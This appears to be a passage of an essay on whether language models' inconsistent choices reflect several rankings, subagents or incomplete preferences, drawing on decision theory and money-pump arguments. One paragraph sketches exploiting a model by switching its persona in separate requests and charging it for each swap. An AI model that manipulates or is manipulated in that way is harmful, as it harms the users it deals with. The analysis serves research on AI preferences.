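Huang also measured each model's position without a forced choice by asking it to rate the two courses of action in 24 different formats. The ratings were fairly stable, typically varying by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also agreed well with the decisions models stated in their own words, with a median correlation of 0.87. The biases in the yes-or-no answers were largest where the ratings showed that a model was nearly undecided.

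This supports the view that much of the apparent inconsistency comes from requiring models to give their judgment as a short answer. But Huang's models judged one dilemma at a time and didn't compare options from a common list, so the study can't show whether their judgments would form a single ranking. Stable average ratings could also hide a minority of answers that reflect a different view.

One can look for such a minority in a model's written reasoning. Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing the topics in that reasoning to check whether their components are real. If one component favours vulnerable people and another favours people of high status, the reasoning behind the two kinds of answer should cite different considerations. A model that is merely unsure about a few items should give similar reasons throughout and vary its answers on those items.

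## Would several coherent types make the model several agents?

If researchers sorted a model's runs and found two coherent types, that alone would not make the model two agents, because several utility functions can describe very different kinds of chooser. The model might follow one ranking at a time, as in most of the examples so far. It might instead prefer A to B only if every ranking puts A higher. Or it might have a single utility function that depends on the context, such as who the user is.

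Forced choices may not distinguish between these possibilities. Let A− be a slightly worse version of A, and suppose one ranking is A, A−, B and the other is B, A, A−. If the model uses each ranking half the time, it picks A over B half the time, A− over B half the time, and A over A− every time. A committee would prefer A to A− and have no preference between B and either of them. If it had to choose and did so at random, it would make the same choices at the same rates.

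The predictions differ more when the prompt allows the model to decline, or says that it already has one of the options.

| Situation | Rankings take turns | Every ranking has a veto | Utility depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| May answer "neither" to A or B | Picks one, but not always the same one | "Neither" | Picks the one that suits the context |
| Has A, may swap it for B | Sometimes swaps | Keeps A | Swaps if the context favours B |
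| Has B, may swap it for A | Sometimes swaps | Keeps B | Swaps if the context favours A |

A refusal to choose between A and B could also mean that the model is indifferent, or that its developers trained it to avoid the subject. Adding A−, a slightly worse version of A, helps distinguish these explanations. An indifferent model should pick B over A−, since the change breaks the tie. A committee would still decline to choose between B and A−, but would pick A over A−. A model that declines even that choice is probably avoiding the subject.

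Keeping the current option is weaker evidence of a committee, because a single utility function could include a bonus for whatever the model already has. A model with that bonus would still choose readily between A− and B when it had neither.

### Preferences with gaps

Economists call the committee's preferences incomplete, because for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern ruled this out in their theorem on expected utility, although they conceded that people may not always be able to decide which of two options they prefer. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show what remains of the theorem when preferences can be incomplete.

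The options in their theorem are lotteries, which give each prize some probability. They keep the assumption that preferences are transitive and add two others. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which is preferred, and a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries must also hold in the limit. There is then a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U.

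We can't count agents by counting the functions in U, because different sets can represent the same preferences. If two functions both give p a higher expected value than q, so does their average. Adding the average to U therefore does not change the preferences it represents, so two, three or infinitely many functions can describe the same chooser.

There is also always a single utility function that agrees with every preference the chooser does have. A model with gaps in its preferences could use this function to settle all its forced choices, and would then pass every consistency test. If it settled them at random instead, in a quarter of runs it would pick B over A, A− over B and A over A−, which is a cycle. Aguiar and colleagues list indecision among the possible causes of GARP violations. Gaps can therefore go undetected in a consistency test or look like errors.

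Detecting gaps in preferences from choices alone takes further assumptions. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some options can't be compared. They show that a researcher who knows only the overall share of people choosing each option can sometimes reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. This requires an instrumental variable, roughly an outside influence unrelated to people's tastes. They apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

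Groups are a natural source of gaps in preferences. A 2002 draft by Dubra and colleagues includes the example of a bargaining coalition with one utility function for each member. But it also mentions a single person's indecision, and the theorem applies equally to both.

### Wentworth's committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a committee is often a better model of a decision-making system than a single utility function. In one example, an agent keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. It prefers either to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to either alone. Two subagents, one that wants pepperoni and one that wants mushrooms, can represent these preferences if the agent swaps only when neither subagent is left worse off.

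The same construction works for any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of subagents needed is called the order dimension. More than one committee of that size may represent the same preferences. For example, if an agent has no preference among A, B and C, its two subagents could rank them A-B-C and C-B-A, or B-A-C and C-A-B.

Wentworth uses committees mainly because a system's choices can depend on its history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. A financial market behaves similarly, because past trades determine which traders have money now. A language model's earlier answers in a conversation can also affect its later ones.

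### Can someone exploit the gaps?

A common argument in AI safety is that advanced AI systems will end up maximising expected utility, because any other system would sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that none of the theorems usually cited proves the second claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes completeness and doesn't mention exploitation.

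A separate argument is that gaps make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent has A, has no preference between A and B or between B and A−, and prefers A to A−. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept A. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy: never take an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A, it would keep B and refuse A−. It never has to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

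The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a trader could swap options the agent can't compare, in whichever direction completed the money pump. But the policy blocks those swaps. Another reply was that an agent which remembers what it turned down will gradually behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts that this could happen after enough different choices, but it might take a very long time.

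The policy also needs an exception for bad luck. An agent might reasonably turn down X for a better gamble, lose, and then be offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it now has. It should take that offer, so Thornley limits the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down X.

### Would the subagents merge?

By June 2023, Wentworth had changed sides. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of a committee would agree to give up some of their vetoes and so turn into a single utility maximiser. Their example uses two people who share a pizza:

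| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni.

Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will then be offered one swap, either mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. With the vetoes, David gets 2 on average and John gets 1.5. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. They now act on one complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

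If they were twice as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, the same agreement would leave David no better off. But if David gave up the veto with probability one half, the chance of ending with anchovy would stay the same and some mushroom pizzas would become pepperoni, so both would gain again. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a bargain exists whenever a committee prefers B to A but can't compare C with either.

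In the replies to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley points out that the loss comes from judging each swap separately. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of swaps and rule out any that is worse than another for at least one member and better for none. It would accept anchovy if it knew that pepperoni was coming, and its preferences could stay incomplete. If it didn't know, it would never learn what it had missed, so the loss would give it no reason to change.

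Wentworth answers that an agent often doesn't know which trades will come up. Thornley responds that the agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery and compare lotteries in the same way. But Thornley concedes that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead, and that training might do this too. This seems the most plausible way for a language model's subagents to merge, since they wouldn't have to negotiate.

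Other replies describe cases where the bargain fails. The burden of making and enforcing a contract may outweigh its benefits. Some choices are also irreversible. If two people are stranded and a boat can save only one, neither has much reason to give up the place for a later favour. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that the members must roughly agree about which offers are likely.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns Thornley's idea into a formal rule and proves that an agent following it avoids plans that are worse by its own standards, even under uncertainty. Wentworth replied that such an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that the agent could just as well have picked another plan. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up,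 but it didn't prefer hay when it set off.

A committee that follows such a rule can make the same choices as a chooser that draws one ranking at random and keeps it. One person who replied to Thornley suggested describing incomplete preferences as a die roll that selects a utility function before the game begins, and Thornley thought this sounded right. Finding several types among a model's runs therefore wouldn't show whether the model contains several rankings or has one set of preferences with gaps. We would learn more by telling the model that it already has one of the options, or by letting it answer "neither".

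### A money pump against changing rankings

If rankings take turns, the length of each turn matters a great deal. Suppose a chooser has either A or B. One of its rankings favours A and the other favours B, and under either ranking it would pay more than $1 to swap the other item for its favourite. A trader repeatedly offers to swap the two for $1. This trader deals with the chooser directly, unlike the one in the money pump index, who exploits a record of past purchases.

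After each offer, the chooser has whatever its current ranking favours, so it pays at the next offer only if the ranking has changed. If the ranking changes between offers with probability r, the trader collects an average of 100r dollars from the 100 offers that follow the first.

| Chooser | Average paid over 100 offers |
|---|---|
| Two rankings, equally likely, redrawn for every offer | $50 |
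| Two rankings, used 70% and 30% of the time, redrawn for every offer | $42 |
| One ranking, with errors in 10% of choices | $18 |
| Two rankings, with a 1% chance of switching before each offer | $1 |
| Two rankings, one of them kept for the whole exchange | $0 |
| Two rankings, each with a veto | $0 |

Each payment is reasonable under the ranking that is active at the time. But after two swaps, the chooser has its original option and $2 less, which is worse under both rankings.

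How long each ranking lasts matters at least as much as how many rankings there are. If the chooser had ten equally likely rankings, each favouring a different option, a trader who could supply any of those options would collect $90 instead of $50. But if the chooser drew one ranking and kept it, the trader would collect nothing after the first offer, and the chooser would behave like a single agent with stable preferences throughout that exchange. A chooser whose ranking changed with every answer would also be hard to describe as several agents, because none of them would last long enough to carry out a plan.

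The pump doesn't show why a choice changed. A chooser with a single ranking that makes errors also loses money, as the table shows, so a loss is not evidence of several rankings. Repeated payments aren't always losses either. Someone who pays to swap a cold drink for a hot one whenever the weather turns gets something each time. The argument works only if the option the chooser ends up with is what matters. It also assumes that the chooser doesn't foresee the next change, since it could then refuse to pay for something it would soon want to give back.

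This pump doesn't work against a utility function that depends on context unless the trader can control the context. With a language model, the trader might do so by writing the prompt. Personas can change which tasks a model prefers, so a trader could assign a new persona before each offer and charge for every swap. The model might detect this if the earlier swaps were still in the conversation, but not if each offer came in a separate request.

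### Describing the options finely enough

Any chooser can be defended against a charge of inconsistency by redescribing its options. Thornley describes an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. The same defence could treat a model's changing rankings as one ranking over options such as "A, as the third answer in this conversation". Any pattern of choices would then fit a single ranking, as it would if each wording of a prompt counted as a separate option.

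In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying home, because staying home would then be cowardly. His choices form a cycle unless staying home after turning down the mountains counts as a different option from staying home after turning down Rome.

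Broome answers that we should treat two options as different only if the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. Maurice is consistent if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Otherwise, the two are the same option and his preferences are irrational.

This keeps the requirement of consistency from being empty, but someone has to judge which differences can justify a preference. Broome thinks this is a problem for anyone who follows David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational in itself. On that view, any difference could matter to someone, so any pattern of choices could be consistent.

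Some of these judgements are easy to make about language models. A user's budget can justify choosing a different hotel room, but the order of the rooms in the prompt can't justify it. The judgement is harder when a persona changes the model's moral choices, because it depends on whether playing a character is a good reason to choose differently.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle it

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raise a more basic problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. We observe only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

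Suppose a model always picks A over B. It might have a preference for A and a planner that satisfies it, a preference for B and a planner that always does the opposite of what would satisfy it, or no preference and a planner that simply outputs A. Each explanation can be extended to match any further choices, so even knowing how the model would behave in every possible situation would not show which one is correct.

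Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour contains a full description of it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The strange pairs are already almost that simple. One of them consists of only the behaviour and a short instruction to reward whatever the agent does. A realistic account of an agent's wants and biases could easily be more complicated, because it also has to separate the effects of the wants from those of the biases.

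A model that picks A over B 70% of the time could have two rankings, or one ranking that it follows with errors. It could even prefer B and usually fail to choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example when they treat a choice that someone immediately regrets as a mistake. It is less clear which assumptions suit a language model, because its expressions of regret may only imitate those in its training text.
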